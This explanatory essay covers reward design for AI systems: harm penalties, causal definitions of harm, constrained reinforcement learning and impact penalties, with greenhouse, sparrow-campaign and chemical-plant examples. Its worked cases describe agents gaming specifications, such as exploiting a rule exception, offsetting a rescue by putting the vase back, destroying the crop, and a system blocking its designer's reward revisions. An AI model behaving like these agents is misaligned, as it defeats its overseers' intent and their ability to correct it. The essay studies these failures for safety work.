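An extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 would avoid the need for this modelling, but only while treatment 2 is the one that kills patients who would have recovered. If conditions change and the two treatments swap effects, both still have a recovery rate of 80%, so the penalty steers the system towards treatment 1, which is now the harmful one. Retraining on the new data would not help, because the penalty is part of the objective.

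Richens and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, as ordinary reward functions do. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action gives the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Their theorem covers cases with a default action and at least two others, where the person's utility depends on outcomes and not just on the system's action. In these cases, for any factual objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that an optimal policy for that objective takes strictly harmful actions. Optimal policies for an objective that subtracts harm itself, with any positive weight, never do so.

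The theorem proves that a damaging change exists but does not show that it is likely. It uses Richens and colleagues' own definition of harm, and its guarantee for the harm penalty assumes a correct causal model. A system that uses the right definition of harm could still choose the wrong treatment if its causal model is wrong.

### The choice of default

Under the definition, how much harm an action causes depends on the default action it is compared with. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a passing bystander with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated, and the patient dies. The natural default for a bystander is not to treat, so the bystander causes zero harm. A doctor who leaves a patient untreated against clinical guidelines does cause harm, because the default for a doctor is to treat. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, but they compare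 the choice to choosing a control group in a drug trial.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that measuring harm against a default action can excuse real harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor took the default action, so the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that to judge whether the drug hurt the patient, we should compare the outcome with giving no drug. That works for judging a single case afterwards, but a designer has to choose the default before training, and the system will never be penalised for taking it.

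Beckers and colleagues instead propose judging outcomes against a default utility, a baseline level of well-being. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes this outcome rather than a better one. For example, suppose a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the collision would have. If the default is for Bob to be unhurt, the car has harmed him. It has not "strictly" harmed him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob may argue that he would have escaped unhurt if the car had alerted him. If so, the harm is strict.

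Their test of causation also covers harms that someone else was about to do. In another of their examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so a simple comparison with inaction shows no harm, and a penalty based on it would be zero. Under the definition in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by the same three researchers, some facts can stay as they actually were when we imagine a different action. If the drone does not bomb the camp and the rebels still do not attack, the refugees survive, so the drone caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a second version of their measure, which ignores the action's effects on what other people do. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to ignore gives the modeller too much freedom.

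Measuring harm against a default utility can count failing to prevent harm as causing it. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But then Alice has harmed Bob too, because giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. Alice causes no harm if her action is instead compared with a default action, which here is keeping the clubs.

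Both proposals still require a judgement about what people owe one another. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it shows where people disagree. They point out that a waiter who gets no tip is worse off than expected in the United States but not in much of Europe.

### Matching the penalty to the task

Penalising a harm regardless of who causes it suits a system whose job is to reduce that harm and which can do little else. A fire sprinkler should respond to a fire no matter who started it, and it cannot restrain anyone. As a system gains more ways to act on people, the same penalty gives it more reasons to control them. For harms outside the system's task, it therefore becomes safer to penalise only those the system itself causes.

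Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, treats the distinction as a matter of degree. It considers harms that Claude causes directly to be generally worse than those that happen through another person's free choice, just as a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Claude also need not act as the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that use the model can have their own safeguards. A penalty that permits standing by is harder to justify when no one else can prevent the harm.

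The grower can use both ideas. Aphids lower the harvest wherever they came from, so the task reward already gives the system a reason to control them. For the bees, the grower can add a causation-based penalty of 1 point for each one the system kills. Leaving the neighbour's bees alone then scores 96, and poisoning 30 of them scores 66.

If the grower also wants the system to warn the neighbour about the spray, the penalty can use Richens and colleagues' measure with sending a warning as the default action. The system then loses 30 points for staying silent if the neighbour would have listened. If the neighbour would have sprayed anyway, the bees would have died even with a warning, so the system loses nothing and has no reason to lock the shed.

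## Deciding what belongs to the penalised class

The greenhouse penalty counts bees and ladybirds along with aphids because all are insects. A designer who defines a class by a single property can easily include useful members. Similarly, a rule against dangerous requests to a chatbot can cover harmless requests that resemble them.

This mistake changes what the system does at a penalty weight of 2, but not at a weight of 1, because releasing ladybirds still scores highest there. The table compares the harvest minus 2 points per insect with the harvest minus 2 points per aphid.

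| Action | Harvest | Insects left | Aphids left | Reward, counting all insects | Reward, counting only aphids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release ladybirds | 96 | 20 | 4 | 56 | 88 |
| Spray | 68 | 2 | 2 | 64 | 64 |
| Clear the greenhouse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 60 | 50 | 40 | −40 | −20 |

The system sprays if the penalty covers all insects and releases ladybirds if it covers only aphids. The grower harvests 28 units less after spraying than after releasing ladybirds. Without the harvest term, clearing the greenhouse would still score best under either definition.

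Aphids are an easy case because in this greenhouse they only do harm. It is harder to decide what to do about an animal that eats both the crop and its pests.

### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1958, China began a campaign to exterminate four pests, including sparrows. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how killing the sparrows affected harvests and deaths. Farmers had told Mao Zedong that sparrows ate grain, and they do, especially in winter. In spring and summer, sparrows also eat insects, including locusts and other crop pests, and insects can make up 70–80% of a fledgling's diet. The biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744 and had to import new ones after pests broke out. Mao went ahead, and people killed about two billion sparrows within two years. A famine between 1959 and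 1961 killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people.

Nobody had counted the sparrows beforehand, so Frank and colleagues used modern bird sightings and data on climate and soil to score how suitable each county was for sparrows. They took crop records for 610 rural counties from local histories published decades later, which they consider more reliable than the official statistics of the time. They then compared how harvests changed after 1958 in more and less suitable counties. If killing sparrows damaged crops, the counties that had more sparrows to lose should have done worse.

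Between 1958 and 1961, rice output fell by a further 5.3% and wheat output by a further 8.7% for every standard deviation higher a county scored (a standard deviation measures how much the counties typically differ). Before the campaign, harvests in the high-scoring counties had not been falling behind those in other counties. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did not suffer the same decline.

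The government made the shortage worse by taking more grain from the high-scoring counties, probably because it expected their harvests to improve once the sparrows were gone. In 1960, Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin was still calling the campaign a success, saying that the sparrows had mostly disappeared and yields were growing. That year, a county one standard deviation higher on the score had 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, against an average of 33.9.

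Frank and colleagues add up the effects across counties and attribute 19.6% of the crop output lost in the famine, and 1.95 million deaths (6.5% of the total), to the killing of sparrows. Under other reasonable assumptions, the share of lost output ranges from about 13% to 26%.

The evidence for crop damage is stronger than that for the number of deaths. When Frank and colleagues pool the years 1958 to 1961 and use the full range of scores, the estimated effect on deaths is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect is clearer when they compare the upper half of counties with the lower half, or look at 1960 alone. To calculate the national totals, they also assume that damage rises in proportion to the score. There are no detailed records of pest outbreaks, so they infer that insects caused the losses from the timing, location and crops affected. The campaign also coincided with the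 Great Leap Forward, a drive to collectivise farming and expand industry that damaged agriculture in other ways. Frank and colleagues control for several of its policies, and the main pattern remains. They also think it unlikely that killing sparrows would have caused all these deaths without the misguided grain quotas.

Sparrows ate grain, so a penalty for each sparrow would have counted a real harm, but it would have left out the grain that sparrows saved by eating insects. To decide whether something belongs in the penalised class, a designer therefore needs to estimate both the harm it does and what would happen if it were gone.

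### Penalising a stand-in for harm

A penalty can also count the wrong quantity, because designers often penalise something easy to measure, such as weight or number, instead of the harm they care about. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to its output. To protect the environment, the designer subtracts a penalty for the mass of waste the plant releases. The system can choose among many reactions, whose waste ranges from harmless oxygen to toxic chemicals.

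Suppose two reactions each make 100 units of product. One releases 10 kilograms of toxic waste, and the other releases 50 kilograms of oxygen. If each unit is worth 1 point and λ points are subtracted per kilogram, the system's options score as follows.

| Option | Product | Waste | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic reaction | 100 | 10 kg, toxic | 100 − 10λ |
| Oxygen reaction | 100 | 50 kg, harmless | 100 − 50λ |
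| Shut the plant | 0 | none | 0 |

Without a penalty, the two reactions tie, and the system might happen to choose the harmless oxygen reaction. Any penalty weight between 0 and 10 makes the outcome worse, because the system then prefers the toxic reaction. Any weight above 10 makes it shut the plant. No weight makes the oxygen reaction score highest, so Lindner and colleagues conclude that tuning the weight does not solve the problem.

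If the penalty counted only toxic waste, the oxygen reaction would score 100 and win at any positive weight. But in Lindner and colleagues' example, nobody knows in advance all the reactions the system might find. The designer would have to judge how harmful each possible waste product is, and could easily get some wrong. A cautious designer could treat every unfamiliar substance as toxic until someone has tested it. The plant would then sometimes forgo a harmless reaction, but it would gain nothing by switching to an untested poison.

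### What happens to things the reward leaves out

The mass penalty leaves out toxicity, and a penalty on sparrows leaves out the insects they eat. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising an objective that leaves out anything people value eventually does unlimited damage.

The model represents the world as a list of attributes, each scored so that more is better. The absence of pests could be one attribute and the size of the crop another. People's utility rises with every attribute. So does resource use, which cannot exceed a fixed limit. Once the resources are fully used, the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer's reward rises with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one.

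If the system settles in a state that maximises this reward, every attribute the reward omits has its lowest possible value. If one did not, the system could lower it further, use the freed resources for an attribute the reward includes, and earn a higher reward.

That may not matter much if the floor is high. The main theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. For any level of utility, however low, the states that are worth at least that much and that the resources allow, ignoring the floors, must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than that level. The condition typically holds when spending resources on each attribute brings diminishing returns.

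If the condition holds, maximising any reward that omits an attribute brings utility down to the chosen level or lower, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true whatever method the system uses. If the condition fails, the guarantee fails for at least one such reward.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example with two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Their total value is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below 0, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the world starts with 3 of each, a system rewarded only for happiness raises happiness to 4.25 and lets beauty fall to 0, which reduces the total from 6 to 4.25.

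Lowering the floor for beauty shows how the damage grows.

| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final beauty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | −1 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

Happiness can never exceed about 4.32, however much beauty the system gives up. The system still keeps giving up beauty, because even a tiny gain in happiness raises the reward and losing beauty doesn't lower it.

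Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a service that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of these in the reward. For every pair, the service eventually leaves people worse off than when it started. When the reward covers revenue and engagement, total utility rises at first and then falls, so a designer who checked only the early results would think the reward was working.

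### Limits of the theorem

Neth argues that the theorem does not show that an incomplete reward will do harm in any particular case. In the happiness example, a world that starts with 2 of each has a total of 4, and the system raises this slightly to 4.25. The floor at 0 prevents further losses. Likewise, the greenhouse system can destroy no more than the whole harvest. The theorem also does not show how quickly the damage arrives.

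Neth also objects that the condition excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we rescale the total value of happiness and beauty to lie between 0 and 1, without changing which states are better than others. The condition then fails, but a system rewarded for happiness still sacrifices beauty as before. So the theorem can overstate the danger where the lowest possible values are high, and it can also fail to cover cases in which an incomplete reward does harm.

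A reward that includes every attribute can still weigh them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider a restaurant run by an AI system whose reward depends on the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many poor meals. Some rewards that rise with both attributes still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

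Cross and colleagues prove a general version for worlds where the attributes have upper and lower limits. For any state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, some reward that rises with every attribute steers a system towards that state, even if people value the state very little. They acknowledge that this proves only that such rewards exist, not that designers are likely to write them. A system with such a reward at least does not waste resources, since it never gives up one attribute without gaining in another.

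### Remedies that work in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes can make an incomplete reward safe, assuming the condition above and diminishing returns. One is to have the system leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the reward also values the remaining attributes as people would in those circumstances, any increase in reward is a real improvement. But the designer would need to know which attributes the reward omits. In practice, researchers try to limit changes to the environment in general, or ask people which features matter.

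The other change is to let the designer revise the reward at regular intervals. Revisions are not enough if the system can be wasteful, because the system might destroy much of something valuable for a negligible gain before the first one. In that case, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system never changes an attribute more than its reward requires. The designer should then reward whichever attributes currently bring people the most utility for the resources they use, and update the choice as the world changes.

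For example, suppose Neth's world starts with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, for a total of 6. At that point, a small amount of resources adds four times as much beauty as happiness, so the designer rewards beauty. The advantage shrinks as beauty rises and disappears when there are 3.32 units of each. Stopping the system there gives the highest possible total, 6.64. If it keeps running, beauty rises to 4.25 but happiness falls to 0, so the total drops to 4.25.

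Combining the two changes brings the system to the best possible state in worlds with any number of attributes. In each round, the designer rewards the attributes that bring the most and the least utility for their resources, and the system holds all the others fixed. The designer must be able to compare every attribute, including those the reward omits. The method therefore suits attributes that are hard to write into a reward better than attributes nobody has thought of.

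Revision also works only if the designer checks the system often relative to how fast it changes the world, and the system does not prevent the designer from changing its reward. A grower who checks the greenhouse after the first spraying can correct the penalty, but the spraying has already killed the bees. Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on China's list of pests in 1960, but by then sparrows had almost disappeared, and the government reportedly had to import 250,000 from the Soviet Union.

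## Setting the size of the penalty or replacing it with a limit

After defining the penalised class, a designer has to decide how heavily to weight it against the task. In the greenhouse, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 2 made the system spray instead of releasing ladybirds. A designer can avoid choosing a weight by setting a limit on penalised outcomes or by ranking the two goals so that the system serves one first.

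Let T be the task reward that a policy can expect to earn, and C the amount of the penalised class that it can expect to produce or leave behind, which researchers call the cost. The three forms are then:

- **Weighted penalty:** choose the policy with the highest T − λC.
- **Limit:** among the policies for which C is at most *d*, choose the one with the highest T.
- **Ranking:** among the policies with the lowest C, choose the one with the highest T.

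This ranking puts the penalty first, so the task only settles ties. A designer can also put the task first.

### Which weights work in the greenhouse

The weight λ is the number of units of harvest the system will give up to have one insect fewer. Releasing ladybirds produces 28 more units than spraying but leaves 18 more insects, so the two actions tie when 28 = 18λ, or λ ≈ 1.56. Clearing the greenhouse removes the last 2 insects that spraying leaves but produces 68 fewer units, so those two tie at λ = 34.

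| What the penalty counts | Ladybirds score highest | Spraying scores highest | Clearing scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All insects | λ below 1.56 | λ from 1.56 to 34 | λ above 34 |
| Only aphids | λ below 14 | λ from 14 to 34 | λ above 34 |

Counting only aphids makes the range of good weights nine times as wide, because ladybirds leave 2 more aphids than spraying does. The grower can therefore misjudge the weight by more when the penalty covers the right class. A heavy enough penalty still destroys the crop under either definition of the class.

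The grower may not need a penalty, because ladybirds score highest even when λ is 0. A separate penalty makes sense only if aphids do harm besides reducing the harvest, such as putting off customers who find them in their salad.

The thresholds also depend on the size of the harvest. If every harvest doubled, the thresholds would double too, and a weight of 2 on all insects would select ladybirds instead of spraying.

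### Setting a limit instead

With a limit, the grower states how many insects are acceptable and the system maximises the harvest without exceeding that number. If the limit covers all insects, the system chooses ladybirds when the limit is 20 or more, spraying when it is 2 to 19, and clearing when it is below 2. Once the system has met the limit, it gains nothing by killing more insects, whereas under a weighted penalty it gains from every insect it removes.

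A limit does not correct a badly defined class. If the grower allows 10 insects of any kind, the system cannot use ladybirds, because the bees and ladybirds alone number 16. If the limit covers only aphids, the system chooses ladybirds at any limit of 4 or more.

A limit can also lead the system to choose a compromise that it would not choose under any penalty weight. Suppose it has a fifth option, a partial spray that treats some of the greenhouse and puts 2 ladybirds in the rest. This leaves 4 aphids, 4 bees and the 2 ladybirds, a total of 10 insects, and gives a harvest of 78. With a limit of 10, this is the best option. With a weighted penalty, it scores higher than the ladybird option only if λ is above 1.8, and higher than full spraying only if λ is below 1.25. No λ meets both conditions, so the partial spray never scores highest.

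The grower can get round this by penalising only the insects above the limit:

reward = harvest − λ × (insects above 10)

The partial spray now scores 78 at any weight λ, full spraying scores 68, and ladybirds score 96 − 10λ. The partial spray has the highest score whenever λ is above 1.8, and clearing the greenhouse does not have the highest score at any weight.

### How a multiplier turns a limit into a weight

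Researchers often train a system to respect a limit by using a weight that adjusts itself. They combine the task reward and the limit in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L = T − λ(C − *d*)

The weight λ is now a Lagrange multiplier. The system looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible, and after each round of training a second rule updates the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + η(C − *d*), or 0 if the result is negative

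Here η is a small step size. The multiplier λ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price for violating the limit. For a given λ, the term λ*d* is the same for every policy, so the system chooses as it would under an ordinary penalty with weight λ.

For example, suppose the grower sets a limit of 10 insects and every season starts with the same greenhouse. λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and the system takes the action that scores highest at the current λ.

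| Season | λ | Action | Insects left | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Ladybirds | 20 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | Ladybirds | 20 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | Spray | 2 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Ladybirds | 20 | +1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | Spray | 2 | −0.8 |

From the second season on, the system repeats a nine-season cycle, using ladybirds in four seasons and spraying in five. It leaves an average of exactly 10 insects, but it never settles on one action or uses the partial spray.

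This mix is the best policy if the system may act at random and the limit applies to the average. Releasing ladybirds with a probability of 4/9 and spraying otherwise gives an average harvest of 80.4, which beats the 78 from the partial spray. At λ ≈ 1.56, ladybirds and spraying score the same, so every mix of them does too. A weight can therefore make the best mix one of the top-scoring policies, but it doesn't determine how often the system should take each action. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves more generally that, for a broad class of policies, adjusting a limit and adjusting a weight give the same set of best trade-offs.

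Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. It can do this by choosing at random between the two moves open to it at each step. However, no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that it learns this policy, and training with multipliers may not settle on it either. They propose continuing to update the multipliers while the trained agent runs, and prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent then meets its requirements in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward.

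If the grower can never accept more than 10 insects, the limit has to apply to each season separately, not to the long-run average. The mixed greenhouse policy would break this limit because it leaves 20 insects in four seasons out of nine, so the partial spray is again the best choice.

### The case for limits

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They note that some compromises cannot be reached with any weight, as with the partial spray, and that finding a good weight is slow because each attempt can take a full training run. In one case, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. A systematic search took seven training runs to find a suitable weight, while a method that uses the limit directly can meet the requirement in one.

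Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average to within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 brought it that close. The classifier trained with a multiplier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the one whose penalty weight came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a weight that worked, but argue that a designer can be much less precise about a step size than about a penalty weight.

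Their last reason for preferring a limit is accountability. Anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and a designer who relaxes the limit has visibly changed the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. For example, a classifier meant to treat two groups equally may end up treating them slightly differently in exchange for accuracy, although nobody decided that this was acceptable.

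Finding suitable weights gets harder as the number of penalties grows. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in video games, where designers want computer-controlled characters to behave in particular ways. Their character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, every weight satisfied it, and many also let the character perform well on the task. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations satisfied both and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations satisfied them all and performed well.

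Roy and colleagues then replaced the weights with limits on how often each behaviour occurred. This worked for single requirements, but when they imposed five at once, the character met all of them and failed to reach its goal, a result similar to the inaction trap. They fixed this by adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of attempts, since the existing task reward was not a strong enough incentive on its own.

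### Where limits cause trouble

Sometimes no policy can meet a limit. Roy and colleagues tested such a case by requiring a character never to touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing until learning broke down and performance collapsed. Capping each multiplier's share of the total weight prevented the collapse, though the requirement remained impossible. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful warning that a limit may be impossible to meet.

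In the greenhouse, a strict limit is more dangerous if the system can meet it. Suppose the grower allows only 1 insect. Spraying leaves 2, so the multiplier rises every season that the system sprays. Once it passes 34, the system clears the greenhouse if it can remove plants. Otherwise, the multiplier keeps rising indefinitely. A limit of zero on a harm that always accompanies the task has the same effect, because the system can meet it only by doing nothing or by destroying whatever the harm depends on.

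Even a limit that a system can meet may be too strict for training. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which agents must avoid hazards, earlier researchers had usually set the limit on safety cost at 25. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports tests with a limit of 0. Methods based on Lagrange multipliers became unstable and could not earn a reasonable reward, but a different method did much better while keeping the safety cost very low.

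Instability also occurs at looser limits. The multiplier responds to past violations, so it can keep rising after the system has begun to improve and then fall too far. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that these swings make agents break their limits during training. They reduced the swings by making the multiplier also respond to the current violation and to how fast the constrained quantity is changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls instability a widely recognised challenge, even with a single multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a newer way to damp the swings, tested only in simulations.

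Ramirez and colleagues accept that training with limits can be difficult, and that a system may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data. But they argue that requirements enforced through penalties won't necessarily hold up any better on new data. They recommend ordinary penalties for soft preferences, where no clear line separates acceptable from unacceptable results.

Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, prefer an adjustable penalty because a hard constraint may be impossible to satisfy. In their method, people label examples of bad decisions and a program learns to recognise similar ones. During training, the system receives a smaller reward, or a larger loss, whenever it makes such a decision. This reduced bad decisions by about 60% in a system that controls internet traffic, 89.4% in one that controls traffic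 lights and 93% in one that plays the game Snake.

Performance held up or improved in the first two cases and fell by about 1.5% in Snake. But the penalised decisions, such as giving a green light to empty lanes while cars queued in others, were also bad for the task. The results are therefore weak evidence about cases where avoiding harm means a real loss of task performance, and the choice of weight matters most in those cases.

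### Serving one goal first

Ranking the avoidance of violations above reward removes the need to set a penalty weight or a limit. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), uses this method to train agents to follow rules. The agent estimates each action's expected reward and expected violations separately. It discards every action that does not minimise expected violations, then takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

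In one of the thesis's examples, a self-driving taxi has to pick up a customer. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi is not allowed to stop on the road because a parking space is nearby.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. A weighted penalty would lead to the same choice if λ were above 40. But if stopping on the road were worth 1,000 points, λ would have to exceed 940. Alcaraz rejects weighted penalties because, if rewards have no upper bound, no weight guarantees that a violation will never be worthwhile for the agent. Alcaraz also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a violation, because that would improve a negative reward and make two violations no worse than one.

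When the possible rewards are bounded, a heavy enough penalty can have the same effect as a ranking. In *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) make each penalty a fixed multiple of the next smaller one. If the penalty for moving one step is 0.1 and the multiple is 50, the penalty is 5 for entering a bad area and 250 for entering a worse one. When actions have predictable results, the multiple is the number of extra steps the agent may take to avoid a bad area, which is easier for a designer to judge than an abstract weight.

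Alcaraz tested the ranked agent on a small simulated map, where it learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In a second version, putting the rules first did not stop the agent from exploiting an exception in them. The rules excused speeding when a taxi was running late with a passenger in the evening, so the agent waited until evening to make the pickup. It earned the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation.

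Strict ranking can also make an agent give up a large reward to avoid a tiny risk of a violation. Alcaraz therefore offers a version that keeps every action whose expected violations are within a set tolerance of the lowest. With a tolerance of 0.3, an agent would prefer an action worth 15 points with 0.2 expected violations to one worth 10 points with none. It would still reject an action worth 20 points with 1 expected violation.

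The taxi can obey every rule and still collect its customer, but the greenhouse system cannot minimise insects and keep its plants. If the grower ranks the insect count first, the system clears the greenhouse, as it did under the pure penalty. A tolerance of 20 insects lets it choose ladybirds, just as a limit of 20 would. But a tolerance is counted from the lowest possible number of insects, so the two differ when that number changes. If the system could not remove plants, the lowest count would be 2, and a tolerance of 18 would allow ladybirds. Some action always falls within the tolerance, so the requirement is never impossible to meet, but the grower no longer knows in advance how many insects the system will accept.

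## Adding a penalty for other changes to the environment

Weights, limits and rankings all apply to things that a designer has already thought to count. An impact penalty is meant to cover everything else without a list, by subtracting points for how far the system changes its surroundings:

reward = specified reward − μ × *d*(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state used for comparison, often the state the environment would be in if the system had done nothing. The deviation measure *d* measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and the weight μ sets how much that difference counts.

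Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the idea with two examples. One agent has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible changes would save the vase but also forbid the omelette. A suitably weighted penalty outweighs the little time saved by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for making the omelette.

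### The greenhouse with an impact penalty

Suppose the grower cannot measure the harvest and gives the system a reward of minus 1 for each aphid left. This pure penalty alone leads the system to clear the greenhouse, so the grower adds an impact penalty with doing nothing as the baseline. The deviation from that baseline is the number of plants and insects the system adds or removes. Releasing ladybirds removes 36 aphids and adds 6 ladybirds, for a deviation of 42. Spraying removes 38 aphids and 10 bees, for a deviation of 48. Clearing the greenhouse removes all the plants and insects, for a deviation of 150.

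| Action | Aphids left | Deviation | Score at μ = 0.01 | Score at μ = 0.1 | Score at μ = 0.5 | Score at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the greenhouse | 0 | 150 | −1.5 | −15 | −75 | −150 |
| Spray | 2 | 48 | −2.48 | −6.8 | −26 | −50 |
| Release ladybirds | 4 | 42 | −4.42 | −8.2 | −25 | −46 |
| Do nothing | 40 | 0 | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |

Clearing scores highest when μ is below about 0.02, spraying from there to 0.33, and ladybirds from 0.33 to 0.86. Above 0.86, doing nothing scores highest.

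At the right weight, the penalty saves the crop and the bees even though the grower's reward includes neither. But the range of good weights is narrow, because the penalty mostly counts changes the task requires. Of the 42 changes the ladybirds cause, 36 are dead aphids. If the grower excludes aphids, the deviation falls to 6 for ladybirds, 10 for spraying and 110 for clearing, and ladybirds score highest at any μ from 0.5 to 6. To do this, the grower has to specify which changes the task requires, which is easy in this greenhouse but much harder in a job with many consequences.

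### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the system began work. This baseline works poorly wherever the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns its reward by reaching a marked square, and it can get there equally fast whether it leaves the dish alone or takes it off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the starting state can never return, so an agent that loses points for this gains by taking the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and it is a form of the clinginess described earlier. In the greenhouse, the neighbour's 30 bees would count as a change from the starting state, so the system would have a reason to shut them out.

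A designer can avoid interference by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent loses no points when this happens. This baseline creates a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues show with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent loses points at every step after the rescue. Once it has collected the reward, it can stop these losses by putting the vase back on the belt. This behaviour is called offsetting, and in this case it defeats the purpose of the task, which was to save the vase.

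*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction. At each step, the penalty compares the consequences of the agent's action with those of doing nothing at that step. The agent incurs a penalty once for lifting the vase off the belt. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

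However, a baseline that moves forward with the agent can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would not save it, so the vase is broken in the baseline too. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. The penalty compares a rollout that begins after the agent's action with one that begins after a step of inaction, and the vase breaks only in the first.

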